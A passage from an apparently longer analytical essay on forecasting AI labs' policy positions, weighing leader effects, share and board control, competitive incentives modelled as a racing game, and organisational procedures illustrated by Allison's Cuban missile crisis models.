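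Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, repeated Bertrand and Schoar's analysis and got generally weaker results. They then shuffled the data by randomly assigning managers to firms where they had never worked, and the manager effects were about as strong as with the managers' real careers. This suggests that the method may find styles where there are none. But Carow (2024), in *A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model for firm-level dependent variables*, used simulations to show that when few managers change firms, shuffled data can appear to explain as much as real data even when manager effects exist. Carow recommends first checking how far shuffling should lower the result in a data set of the same shape. Until someone does that for Bertrand and Schoar's data, their percentages are weak evidence about how much managers matter.

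### How much of a leader's record is luck

Researchers have also estimated how much of the variation in firms' profits is associated with their chief executives, after allowing for the year, the industry and the firm. Estimates have usually been around 15 per cent. In 2014 the management scholar Markus Fitza got 17.7 per cent. When he replaced the profits with random numbers, the chief executives still appeared to account for 13.3 per cent. He concluded that only 3.9 to 5.0 per cent could be clearly distinguished from chance.

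Random numbers produce an apparent effect because a few years of luck rarely average out to zero. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated Fitza's exercise with 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 firms over 20,348 firm-years. Once each firm has its own average, that leaves 3,627 − 1,399 = 2,228 further averages to fit. With purely random data, they should account for about 2,228/20,348 of the variation, or 11 per cent, which is what Quigley and Graffin found.

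A standard statistic, adjusted R², corrects for this. By this measure, chief executives accounted for 13.0 per cent of the variation in real profits and none in the random numbers. With multilevel modelling, which is designed for data in which executives belong to firms and firms to industries, the figures were 21.8 and 0.1 per cent. Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of chief executives is almost indistinguishable from luck, whatever the method.

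Quigley and Graffin's correction deals with the original random-number test, but not with luck that lasts. If a firm has four good years because a competitor failed, and the same person is in charge throughout, the good results will be statistically attributed to that person. However, the dispute is about profits, which depend on customers, rivals and the wider economy. A chief executive has much more control over whether a lab supports a bill, so a small effect on profits wouldn't rule out a large one on lobbying.

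Illness provides a cleaner test. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) studied what happened to firms while their chief executives were in hospital, using data that INSEAD (2020) describes as covering nearly 13,000 small and medium-sized Danish firms. The absences significantly affected profitability and investment. The effects were larger in growing firms and in industries that rely heavily on skilled people, and AI labs fit both descriptions. Hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar effect. But a firm may suffer without its chief executive even if any competent person in the job would have made the same decisions. The study shows that a firm needs someone doing the job, which is a weaker claim than the leader version makes.

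### Leaders who died in office

National leaders often lose office because the economy is doing badly, so comparing growth before and after a change of leader can confuse cause and effect. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) therefore studied leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents, whose deaths had nothing to do with the economy. They left out assassinations, which economic trouble might provoke. They found 57 cases since the Second World War and compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after.

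Growth fluctuates anyway. If yearly growth has a variance of σ², the difference between two five-year averages has a variance of 2σ²/5 even when leaders make no difference. Jones and Olken squared the change in growth around each death, divided it by this expected variance, and averaged the results to get a number they called J. It should be about 1 if leaders don't matter. They got 1.312, so growth varied 31 per cent more around the deaths than ordinary fluctuations would explain. The size of the leader effect, θ, then follows:

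θ = σ × √((J − 1)/5) = 0.060 × √(0.312/5) ≈ 0.015

A leader one standard deviation better than another therefore raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. This estimate treats the quality of successive leaders as unrelated. If good leaders tend to follow good leaders, the true effect is larger.

The average combines very different results for autocracies and democracies. The figure was 2.1 points for autocrats, and the effects were particularly strong where there were no political parties or legislature. Jones and Olken detected no effect on growth in democracies. Leaders' dispositions seem to matter most when nobody can block them, so a forecaster has to know the limits on a leader's power before using the leader's profile.

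Even where leaders matter, growth rose after some leaders' deaths and fell after others, and the average change was close to zero. Neither the leader's age nor time in office predicted the direction. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, later estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically distinguishable from zero. Leaders can therefore matter a great deal even if it is very hard to say what replacing a particular one will do.

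Growth is also a weak proxy for how a state would respond to a safety rule. Jones and Olken found clear changes in inflation after the deaths of autocrats, but the evidence on government budgets and trade policy was ambiguous. They found no unusual change in wars, though wars are so rare that 57 deaths might be too small a sample to detect a change.

### What advisers bring into the room

A chief executive can't personally check whether a test for biological risk is any good, what a bill's third clause requires, or how a legislator will react, so other people supply the answers. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2023) proposes a theory of how states act that starts from this reliance on others. Leaders ask for advice because foreign policy is uncertain and complex. Advisers have lasting dispositions, such as a readiness to use force,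 which influence the facts they mention, how they analyse them and what they recommend. The leader still decides, but using material the advisers selected.

Those who think leaders matter most reply that leaders choose their advisers and can ignore them. Lyndon Johnson kept his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, out of discussions on Vietnam in 1965 after Humphrey opposed escalation. Some leaders keep a harmless dissenter among their advisers to make a settled question look open. If advisers only repeat what the leader already thinks, knowing their dispositions adds nothing to a forecast. Jost and colleagues argue that advisers' views do not merely mirror the leader's, and their archival study of American presidents supports this.

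In the adviser version of this view, a forecast of what a lab will do depends on who briefs the chief executive about the testing law. The head of safety may start with what the tests could catch, while a lawyer might start with the risk that published failures will end up in court. The chief executive could come away from each briefing with a different idea of what the lab should do, even if neither adviser lies or argues for a position.

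### One lab, three forecasts

Suppose 70 per cent of a lab's employees say in a survey that they support the testing law. Their chief executive has spent two years telling interviewers that regulation will let foreign rivals take the lead. The chief executive, general counsel, head of policy and head of safety meet to decide the lab's position.

A forecaster who knows who attends the meeting might expect the lab to support the testing but lobby against publishing the results. That is the obvious compromise, because the head of safety wants the tests, the lawyer worries about publication, and the head of policy thinks outright opposition would annoy legislators the lab will need later. Someone who has read only the survey will instead expect the lab to back the law, while someone who has studied only the chief executive will expect a fight.

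The survey may still be the best guide to the testing, but it is little help in predicting the lobbying unless employees learn about the position early enough to object. The chief executive's interviews are more useful if he decides alone or before the meeting. To rely on the attendance list, a forecaster needs to know who drafted the options and whose advice the chief executive trusts. Outsiders seldom find that out, and they are tempted to use the interviews, which are easy to get.

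### Who holds formal control

Share structures are easier to find, and they show who can overrule whom. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that Anthropic's prospectus creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a company called Founder LLC will hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each of the seven co-founders has one vote on how to use that share while they remain. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* explains that a majority decides, so any four founders can outvote every other shareholder. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* adds that their power does not depend on how much of the company they own.

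The chief executive, Dario Amodei, therefore needs three allies to direct that share. If the seven founders can be ranked by their willingness to accept a strict safety rule, the fourth decides how they vote. Someone who studied only Amodei could miss this, though he has more influence over daily business than over the founders' vote, where he is one of seven.

Anthropic's founders don't control the whole board, because a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic intends the trust to have five independent trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. He also reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them, which would give the staff some formal power as well as the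 threat to leave.

Managers, rather than the trust or the shareholders, normally decide what the lab says about a bill, and the board can replace them. The members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. On the adviser version of this view, those two may deserve as much of a forecaster's attention as the founders, but only if managers consult them about the bill.

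Once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms and, on Mowshowitz's reading, the trust will run the company. The founders' dispositions might therefore be useful for forecasting what the company does in 2027 but not in 2040.

Other labs have different structures. SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, concentrated power in Musk's hands when it sold shares to the public, as The Straits Times reported. A profile of Musk should therefore be more useful for predicting what SpaceX will do than a profile of any one person would be at Anthropic. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Such rights have limits, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 when they forced the board to take back the chief executive it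 had dismissed.

Anthropic's structure protects its founders from shareholders who might want them to put profit first, and the company warned investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests. But the founders' votes don't protect them from competition with rival labs. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says it will allow outside evaluators into the company even if other labs don't, but will adopt the other measures in a set called "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry does. So even someone who knew exactly how much all seven founders feared AI would do better to predict that Anthropic will support rules binding every lab than that it will slow down alone.

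## The view that competition and incentives decide, whoever the members are

Supporters of the incentives view hold that a lab loses customers, investors and staff if it falls behind its rivals, so whoever runs it will end up making much the same choices. They could have predicted Anthropic's conditional promises without knowing anything about its founders.

### How decent people can make up a reckless company

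The AI researcher Vojta Kovařík gives a deliberately simple example in *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*. An AI company has two options. Option A carries a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world and otherwise changes nothing. Option B is certain to lose the company 20 per cent of its market share. A company can't lose more than everything it has, so the end of the world is financially no worse for it than bankruptcy. If its value is proportional to its market share, it can expect to keep 90 per cent of that value under A and 80 per cent under B. On financial grounds alone, it should choose A as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 20 per cent.

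Every employee and shareholder might prefer B, since they would die too, and the shareholders usually own other things as well. The example therefore describes a company that pursues its own revenue and survival, which isn't quite the same as serving its owners. It also doesn't explain how a company could choose A when nobody in it wants to. Kovařík suggests several mechanisms and stresses that none of them requires a conspiracy.

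Pay is the most familiar incentive. It already gets people to work when they would rather stay at home, and a lab can offer a fortune along with a chance to shape the future. CBS News's *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* noted that Anthropic's stock market listing made many of its employees millionaires and even billionaires. Shares probably give staff the strongest reason to stay just before a payout, but some still leave. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026, about two months before he was due to gain full ownership of his shares, according to Business Standard's *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (2026). Wealth can also make it easier to leave. An OpenAI employee who replied to Kovařík under a pseudonym guessed that very competent people who mainly want money quit after a few years anyway.

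Selective hiring works even on people whose minds money wouldn't change. In Kovařík's example, the true risk of Option A is 10 per cent, but people's estimates of it vary. If the company hires only those who think the risk is low enough to accept, its whole staff will sincerely but mistakenly believe that A is the right choice. It might also hire people who are shy about speaking up. The OpenAI employee called selective hiring "very real", because many people who worry about extinction refuse to join the company, and others join and then leave because of the stress. This resembles Schneider's attraction-selection-attrition model, except that here the company's commercial needs determine who fits.

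Even a staff that unanimously opposes Option A may fail to stop it. An employee who expects the company to replace any objector with someone more compliant will conclude that objecting means losing their job and changing nothing. The plan would collapse if everyone refused together, but each person has to decide without knowing whether the others will join in. Kovařík adds that objecting still has some effect, since the company loses time and probably ends up with a less skilled replacement.

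The OpenAI employee knew of only one colleague whom the company had arguably fired for acting on fears about extinction, and thought the case was complicated. Most worried employees who left had felt sidelined. Managers gave promotions and resources to work that obviously helped the company, so safety research did better if it also improved the product or prevented an embarrassing failure. This pressure is milder than the threat of dismissal but may influence more people.

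Kovařík's last main mechanism is control of information. If recognising a danger requires three facts, and three teams that seldom talk know one fact each, everyone can work on the product with a clear conscience. The OpenAI employee doubted that this explained much, because the company had not often compartmentalised information and people who knew more did not seem much more worried.

Kovařík calls his list of mechanisms an "existence proof". It shows that a company could act against the wishes of all its employees, but not that these mechanisms dominate inside real labs. He allows that labs' internal workings might, overall, push them towards responsible behaviour.

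The mechanisms would also produce different workforces. Selective hiring fills a lab with people who aren't worried, while the difficulty of organising dissent means that worried people stay and keep working. The OpenAI employee guessed that the vast majority of colleagues did not take extinction from AI seriously, but Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that many of his former colleagues are terrified of what they are building. If both are right, two labs with very different staff have joined the same race, as supporters of the incentives view would expect. The evidence is thin, though, because the OpenAI employee was guessing and Benton worked on a safety team, where worried people are likely to gather.

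### Selection among firms

Kovařík expects the most successful companies to have habits that help their profits, because companies compete and evolve. The economist Armen Alchian set out a general version of this idea in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that nobody can know which action will maximise profit when the future is uncertain, but that firms still survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, whatever their owners intended.

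Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which had petrol stations. An economist who knew which road that was could predict where people would still be driving, without knowing anything about the drivers. If someone moved the petrol to another road, the traffic would move too, even though no driver had changed course.

This means that surveying an organisation's members can miss the effects of competition. Suppose wages rise and every businessman truthfully tells an interviewer that he hasn't adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour now have lower relative costs and are more likely to survive, so the average surviving firm will still use less labour than before. Similarly, the staff of every AI lab could truthfully say that competition never affected their decisions, even if the labs that survived were the ones that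 happened to release models quickly. Alchian also thought that greater uncertainty made profits more likely to go to the "venturesome and lucky" than to careful people who gather facts, which is discouraging if it applies to AI.

However, Alchian's prediction is about the whole population of firms, and he was explicit that no particular firm need change at all. It may therefore not predict how one lab will respond next year to a law on biological testing, because a single lab could have enough money to keep operating for some time even if competition favours different behaviour.

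Frontier labs also fit the theory poorly. There are only a few of them, and investors or a rich parent company can cover their losses for years. Such a lab survives by persuading its funders, who might value a reputation for caution, especially if they worry about lawsuits. The economist Sidney Winter argued against Alchian that selection exerts little pressure where competition is weak. If a few labs survive for a long time, luck may be the reason. Alchian borrowed an example in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

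One form of selection does operate among a handful of firms, but it is partly a matter of definition, because a lab that stops trying to build the most capable models soon stops being a frontier lab. The fact that every frontier lab is racing is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about how competition affects a company that would rather not race.

Alchian's theory also requires surviving firms to be fast only relative to their competitors. He compared competition to a race in which the relatively fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf". If a rule slowed every lab equally, no lab would be in more danger of being outcompeted than before.

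### States under rivalry

The best-known version of the incentives view for governments comes from Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of a school of international relations called neorealism. In *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy* (1996), Waltz describes his theory, which treats each state as a single actor that wants to survive. He argues that states' dealings with one another create a structure that constrains them all, so states in similar positions behave similarly despite their internal differences. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, he rejected the assumption that a human lust for power is enough to cause war. On this account, two governments made up of peaceful people can still end up in an arms race.

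The American government's position on AI in September 2026 fits this pattern. President Trump refused to slow AI development and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He also dismissed the dangers as a hoax, but an official who took them seriously could have made the same decision out of fear that China would keep going.

Waltz warned against using his theory in this way. He wrote that it can explain a state's behaviour only when external pressures dominate its internal disposition, "which seldom happens". He compared states to firms in an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers. In a perfectly competitive market a firm must do what the market requires or fail, so economists can ignore what goes on inside it. Firms in an oligopoly are under pressure too, but they have some choice in how they respond, so economists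 can't predict with certainty what they will do from a theory of the market alone. Frontier labs are literally an oligopoly, so the warning applies to them even more directly than to states.

American politicians facing the same rivalry with China also disagreed. Trump rejected a slowdown, while the House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries urged immediate action and Representative Ro Khanna called for a full pause on self-improving AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. Rivalry explains why each of them has to answer the argument about China, but forecasters can't predict from it whose answer will become policy.

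People may also identify the structural cause only after the event. Waltz notes that many historians blamed the First World War on two closely balanced coalitions, and that many blamed the Second on states that failed to combine against a stronger alliance. If both balance and imbalance can lead to war, knowing only how power was distributed in 1913 or 1938 would not have helped much in predicting it.

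### Two labs in a race

A simple game shows how competition could produce a race that neither side wants. Two labs each choose whether to slow down or race. In the table, higher numbers are better, and Lab A's result comes first.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Replacing A's chief executive makes no difference unless the new one values the outcomes differently.

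Now suppose a regulator fines any lab it catches racing. Let p be the expected penalty, the chance of being caught times the fine. A lab that races now gets 4 − p if its rival slows and 1 − p if its rival races, while a lab that slows still gets 3 or 0. If p is greater than 1, slowing is better whatever the rival does, so both labs slow and get 3. With a fine of 5, the regulator would need to catch racing labs more than 20 per cent of the time. If p is less than 1, both labs keep racing and are worse off than without the rule, because they also pay fines.

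If the penalty is large enough to work, a lab's payoff is 4 under a rule that binds only its rival, 3 under a rule that binds both, 1 under no rule, and 0 under a rule that binds only itself. A lab can therefore race today and sincerely support a rule that binds everyone. It can also oppose a law that doesn't bind its main competitor, or lobby for wording that hurts that competitor more.

However, a lab may break a rule it campaigned for, because it will still do better by racing if enforcement turns out to be weak. A forecaster might infer from the lab's public position what it wants its rivals to do, but the size of the expected penalty is a better guide to whether the lab itself will comply in substance.

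### What fear changes in the game

Members' dispositions can still matter because they affect the payoffs. If a lab's leaders think racing is wrong and would give up a payoff of more than 1 to avoid it, their reluctance works like a penalty and the lab slows down on its own. The incentives view is therefore true regardless of who the members are only if the leaders' reluctance is weaker than that.

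Fear of a catastrophe works differently from moral reluctance, because a frightened lab can't remove the danger by slowing down alone. Suppose each lab loses d if one or both of them race. If its rival slows, lab A gets 4 − d by racing and 3 by slowing, so it will slow if d is greater than 1. If its rival races, lab A gets 1 − d by racing and −d by slowing, so racing is better by 1 no matter how large d is.

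Two labs whose researchers are terrified of AI may both slow down or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do. This is a serious problem for the forecast that a lab will hold back because its researchers fear AI. Even if those researchers were completely in charge, their lab might still race because they expected the other lab to.

Labs also deal with each other repeatedly, which can make restraint easier. Go back to the original numbers, without the fine or the fear, and suppose each lab slows for as long as the other does but races forever once the other has raced. A lab that breaks the truce gains 1 in that round, by getting 4 instead of 3, and loses 2 in every later round, by getting 1 instead of 3. If δ is the chance that there will be another round, keeping the truce pays when

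2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1/3.

Two labs could therefore restrain themselves without a regulator if each can see what the other is doing. But if they believe that the first to build self-improving AI will win for good, they may see little chance of another round. Benton also points out that companies that agreed to hold back together would currently risk liability under antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors.

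### Racing while asking for a rule

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. The Straits Times reported that he said voluntary action by a single company would not be enough. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. In the game, lab leaders have a good reason to call for regulation, because a rule that binds everyone raises each lab's result from 1 to 3.

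David Sacks, who had been Trump's adviser on AI, replied that labs worried about their unreleased models could slow down without anyone's permission. They could, but in the game a lab that slows alone gets 0 while its rival gets 4. Sacks also suspected the companies of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors. The game is consistent with this suspicion, because a lab would like a rule that binds only its rivals even more than one that binds every lab.

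He added that the companies would face enormous legal liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. That risk gives them a reason to slow down. They were still racing in September 2026, so either the expected liability was too small to deter them or their leaders underestimated it.

Anthropic has promised to let in outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, and they will have permanent, employee-level access to its systems, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would also welcome outside evaluators. This is modest evidence that the two companies meant what they said, because a truce between labs depends on each being able to check the other. But letting evaluators in doesn't require a lab to slow down, and the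 executives risked little by endorsing a slowdown while the president opposed one. A better test would be whether they still support a bill with inspections and heavy fines when it is close to passing.

Amodei also wanted tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China and better protection against theft, so that American companies could slow down and keep their lead. If Lab B is Chinese, these measures would raise the 0 that Lab A gets when it slows and B races. If that payoff rose above 1, A would do better to slow even when B races. But if B slowed, A would still do better to race, because it would get 4 instead of 3. A penalty deals with both reasons to race, but no American regulator can impose one on a lab in China.

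### "Better us than them"

Many people inside the labs think that keeping their company ahead makes everyone safer, so they would reject Kovařík's picture of employees who want to slow their company down but can't. One commenter on his post argued that this belief is at least as important as anything on his list. According to the commenter, staff expect a leading lab to use its influence to promote good policies, take cheap precautions that another company wouldn't bother with, and show the rest of the industry that those precautions are affordable. Amodei similarly wrote in his September essay that refusing to build the technology could leave it to authoritarian powers.

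Staff at a careful lab may be right that staying in the race reduces the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a careless lab would cause a catastrophe 20 per cent of the time if it finished first, and a careful lab 10 per cent of the time. If the careful lab drops out, the risk is 20 per cent. If it stays in and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 15 per cent. But its presence may also make both labs hurry. If haste adds six percentage points to each lab's risk, the total becomes 21 per cent, which is higher than if the careful lab had dropped out. To defend staying in, its staff have to show both that they are more careful than their rivals and that they aren't speeding up the race by much.

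But staff at any lab can say the same thing. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, writes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that each American company believes it must get there first because only it will use AI morally. He rejects this argument and thinks none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely. The companies can't all be the most careful, but several could be right that they are safer than whoever would take their place, since three labs out of four can be more careful than the fourth.

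If a lab's staff say "better us than them", that is weak evidence that the lab is unusually careful, but better evidence about which rules they will accept. People who believe it have a reason to oppose any rule that would let a less careful rival overtake them, however much they fear AI.

Some staff keep working without believing that their lab is better. Coxon described an atmosphere of resignation, in which people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as possible. Benton's former colleagues felt trapped between stopping, which would let less conscientious people replace them, and carrying on, which could make them part of an enormous harm. These people might answer a survey very differently from colleagues who do believe their lab is better, but both groups would keep working.

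### Labs that act differently under the same pressure

The "better us than them" argument works only if it matters who wins. If competition completely determined what labs do, a careful lab in the lead would behave like a careless one, and its staff would gain nothing by keeping it there. People who accept the argument therefore can't also accept the strictest form of the incentives view.

A 2024 post, *Analogies between scaling labs and misaligned superintelligent AI*, argued that labs' commercial incentives pull them away from what is good for humanity, and that when one lab builds bigger models the others have to follow. But labs do seem to differ. The post warned against treating them as equivalent, and judged that Anthropic put much more weight on safety than the rest. A Google DeepMind employee objected that many of the post's charges could equally be made against individual safety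 researchers, who also want money and influence. This is a fair objection to any argument that relies only on incentives, because having a motive to do something doesn't show that a person or a company will do it.

Coxon's career suggests that such differences have limits. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because he considered Anthropic more cautious, and left saying that neither company was acting responsibly. He might have been wrong about either lab, and one person's disappointment can't settle the matter. But his two judgements are compatible, because a lab can be more careful than its rival and still take part in the same race.

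Waltz's comparison with oligopoly leaves room for individual labs to make choices. Competition may leave them little choice about whether to keep up, but considerable choice about how thoroughly they test a model, what they publish and whom they let in to check. Precautions that require almost no sacrifice can't show that the incentives view is wrong, because a company that cared only about profit might take them to please customers or keep its researchers. The cases that count against the view are those in which a lab accepted a disadvantage against a rival that hadn't agreed to do the same. Labs have occasionally held back models without a rule that required it, and testing the view means finding out what they gave up with each delay.

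## The view that procedures and internal bargaining decide

Even when competition leaves a lab free to choose how thoroughly to test a model, that choice is often split among several teams. One team writes the tests, another sets the release date, and a third decides which results are serious enough to report to senior managers. Supporters of the procedures view hold that an organisation's conduct comes mostly from such procedures and from bargaining between the teams.

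### One blockade, three explanations

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and on 22 October President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) gave three explanations of the blockade, each using a different model of government.

Model I treats the United States as one rational person with six options: do nothing, apply diplomatic pressure, approach Castro secretly, invade, bomb the missile sites, or blockade the island. The blockade was firmer than doing nothing and less dangerous than an attack. It used American naval strength close to home, and it left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Someone using Model I infers a country's goals from its actions, and predicts that the country will become less likely to take an action as the disadvantages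 grow. Waltz's theory of states and the game between two labs work the same way.

In Model II, a government is a loose collection of large organisations, each of which does what it has rehearsed. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first preferred a "surgical" air strike, limited to the missiles. The Air Force planned, as usual, to guarantee success, and proposed as many as 500 sorties against missile sites, storage depots, airports and the artillery facing an American naval base. It had not studied a smaller strike in detail, because it classed the missiles as "mobile" and assumed that only extensive bombing would catch them all. In the second week of the crisis, civilian experts worked out that the missiles took six days to move and reassemble. This made the surgical strike an option again, but Kennedy had already announced the blockade.

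A forecaster using Model II expects an organisation to do tomorrow roughly what it is doing today. Allison illustrates this with Pearl Harbor. By 7 December 1941 the American naval commander there had received a war warning and a report that the local Japanese consul was burning papers, yet the Navy did the same things that day as it had on 6 December.

In Model III, the blockade resulted from bargaining among officials who saw different problems. The defense secretary, Robert McNamara, first argued that the missiles hardly changed the military balance. The president's brother Robert feared that a surprise attack would be another Pearl Harbor, while the military chiefs saw a chance to get rid of Castro. When McNamara realised that the president needed a strong response, he backed the blockade as a fallback, and Robert Kennedy and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen joined him. The president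 trusted these three more than he trusted the supporters of an air strike. Allison thought that if any one of several such coincidences had been missing, the president might have ordered the strike.

The models also lead to different forecasts of how a lab will respond to the law on testing for biological-weapons risk. A forecaster using Model I would compare the cost of good tests with the expected penalty for bad ones. One using Model II would find out which tests the lab ran last month and expect it to run the same tests again and present them as compliance. One using Model III would ask who drafts the lab's plan and who can delay it.

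Allison relied on what participants had made public by 1968. They had concealed Kennedy's private agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey, a concession that Kennedy ruled out in Allison's Model I account. Such secrets are a particular problem for Model III, because documents seldom record bargaining and historians have to rely on the bargainers' memories. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein reviewed the 1999 edition of the book that grew out of Allison's work and concluded that it still didn't explain the crisis.

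### Rebuilding the models

Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, praised Allison for comparing explanations but found faults in all three of his models. They thought Model I was too simple to give rational choice a fair test. It leaves out uncertainty and the long-term effects of a decision, and it largely ignores that the other side is choosing too.

They illustrate the last point with a game in which the Soviet Union decides whether to install missiles in Cuba and the United States decides how closely to inspect the island. If the Soviet Union expects casual inspection, it installs missiles. If the United States expects missiles, it inspects intensively, so the Soviet Union prefers not to install them. Intensive inspection is then wasted, so the United States relaxes and the cycle begins again. The only stable outcome is for both sides to act unpredictably.

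Suppose the United States gets 1 if it inspects intensively and finds missiles, −1 if it misses missiles or inspects intensively for nothing, and 2 if it inspects casually and there are none. Let q be the chance that the Soviet Union installs missiles. In the stable outcome the United States must do equally well from either kind of inspection:

q − (1 − q) = −q + 2(1 − q), which means q = 0.6.

Even someone who knew both governments' aims perfectly could therefore predict only a three-in-five chance that missiles would appear. A regulator deciding how often to audit a lab's safety tests is playing a similar game.

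Bendor and Hammond also reject Model II's assumption that organisations with simple rules behave predictably. A simple rule can produce erratic results. If each year's value is 3.7 × x × (1 − x), where x is last year's value, then starting from 0.4 gives 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913, and the values never settle down. Real organisations probably don't follow that rule, but many, such as courts, have so many rules that outsiders can't tell which one they will apply.

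They add that Allison made routines look worse than they are. Without established procedures, Kennedy could hardly have found the missiles or run a blockade. Good procedures can also make an organisation more reliable than its parts. If n teams work independently and each has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, if three independent teams each have a 50 per cent chance of spotting a dangerous flaw in a model, the chance that at least one spots it is 87.5 per cent. So a lab's procedures can make it more or less careful than its employees.

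Bendor and Hammond object that Model III includes almost everything, from budgets to personalities, and so explains very little. They also ask why a president would bargain with people he can dismiss. Subordinates have some leverage if they have allies in Congress or know things the president doesn't, but a president can narrow that gap in knowledge by paying attention. Bendor and Hammond cite a study by Wilfrid Kohl in which bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear preference. Kennedy was paying close attention in October 1962, and they find no evidence that he preferred some other option to the blockade.

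If the same is true in a lab, internal bargaining should have less effect on the lab's position on a famous bill than on the details of a test protocol that the chief executive will never read.

Models II and III can also be hard to tell apart. On 4 October a committee decided to send a U-2 over western Cuba, but the successful flight came ten days later, partly because the CIA and the Air Force argued over whose pilots should fly and then trained Air Force pilots to fly the CIA's planes. The delay came from both a division of labour (Model II) and a quarrel about it (Model III). A forecaster can use this evidence for the procedures view without deciding which model it belongs to.

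### Does where you stand depend on where you sit?

Allison used the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit" to mean that officials' opinions follow from their jobs. When the American armed services argued over the B-36 bomber, an admiral called it a bad gamble with national security, while the civilian head of the Air Force praised its ability to destroy distant targets. Both views were expected, given their jobs. If the saying is right, a forecaster can use an organisation chart instead of personal profiles, because whoever runs a lab's legal team will worry about lawsuits and whoever runs security will worry about leaks.

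The Cuban missile crisis fits poorly with the idea that officials' views follow from their jobs. McNamara ran the Defense Department but opposed the air strike that his military chiefs wanted. Robert Kennedy was attorney general, a job that implies no particular view on bombing Cuba. The political scientist Stephen Krasner objected that presidents choose senior officials who share their values, so officials may agree with the president whatever their department. Jost and colleagues object that an adviser's job doesn't fully explain the advice they give.

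Allison's claim was more modest than the saying. He thought that officials' positions were enough for reliable predictions in many cases, especially about budgets and weapons purchases, but that people also bring their own commitments and sensitivities to a job. If so, a forecaster could use job titles to predict fairly well which teams will fight over who pays for the biological tests, but less well who thinks the model is dangerous.

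### Why companies break rules

*The "Criminology of the Corporation" and Regulatory Enforcement Strategies* (Kagan and Scholz, 1984) describes three views of companies that break rules. Regulators will expect different behaviour and try different remedies depending on which view they hold.

| Picture of the company | Why it breaks the rule | Forecast | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral calculator | Breaking it pays | It will obey when the expected penalty exceeds the savings | More inspections and larger fines |
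| Political citizen | It thinks the rule is unreasonable | It will obey most rules but resist this one, even if obeying is cheap | Persuasion, or a better rule |
| Incompetent organisation | Nobody makes sure that it complies | It will break even rules it supports, and do so again after apologising | Advice, training and clear responsibility |

Suppose a lab misses the deadline for publishing its biological tests. A calculating lab may have decided an early release was worth the fine. A lab that objects on principle may believe publication would help terrorists. In an incompetent lab, the evaluators may have thought the lawyers were sending the report while the lawyers were waiting for the evaluators.

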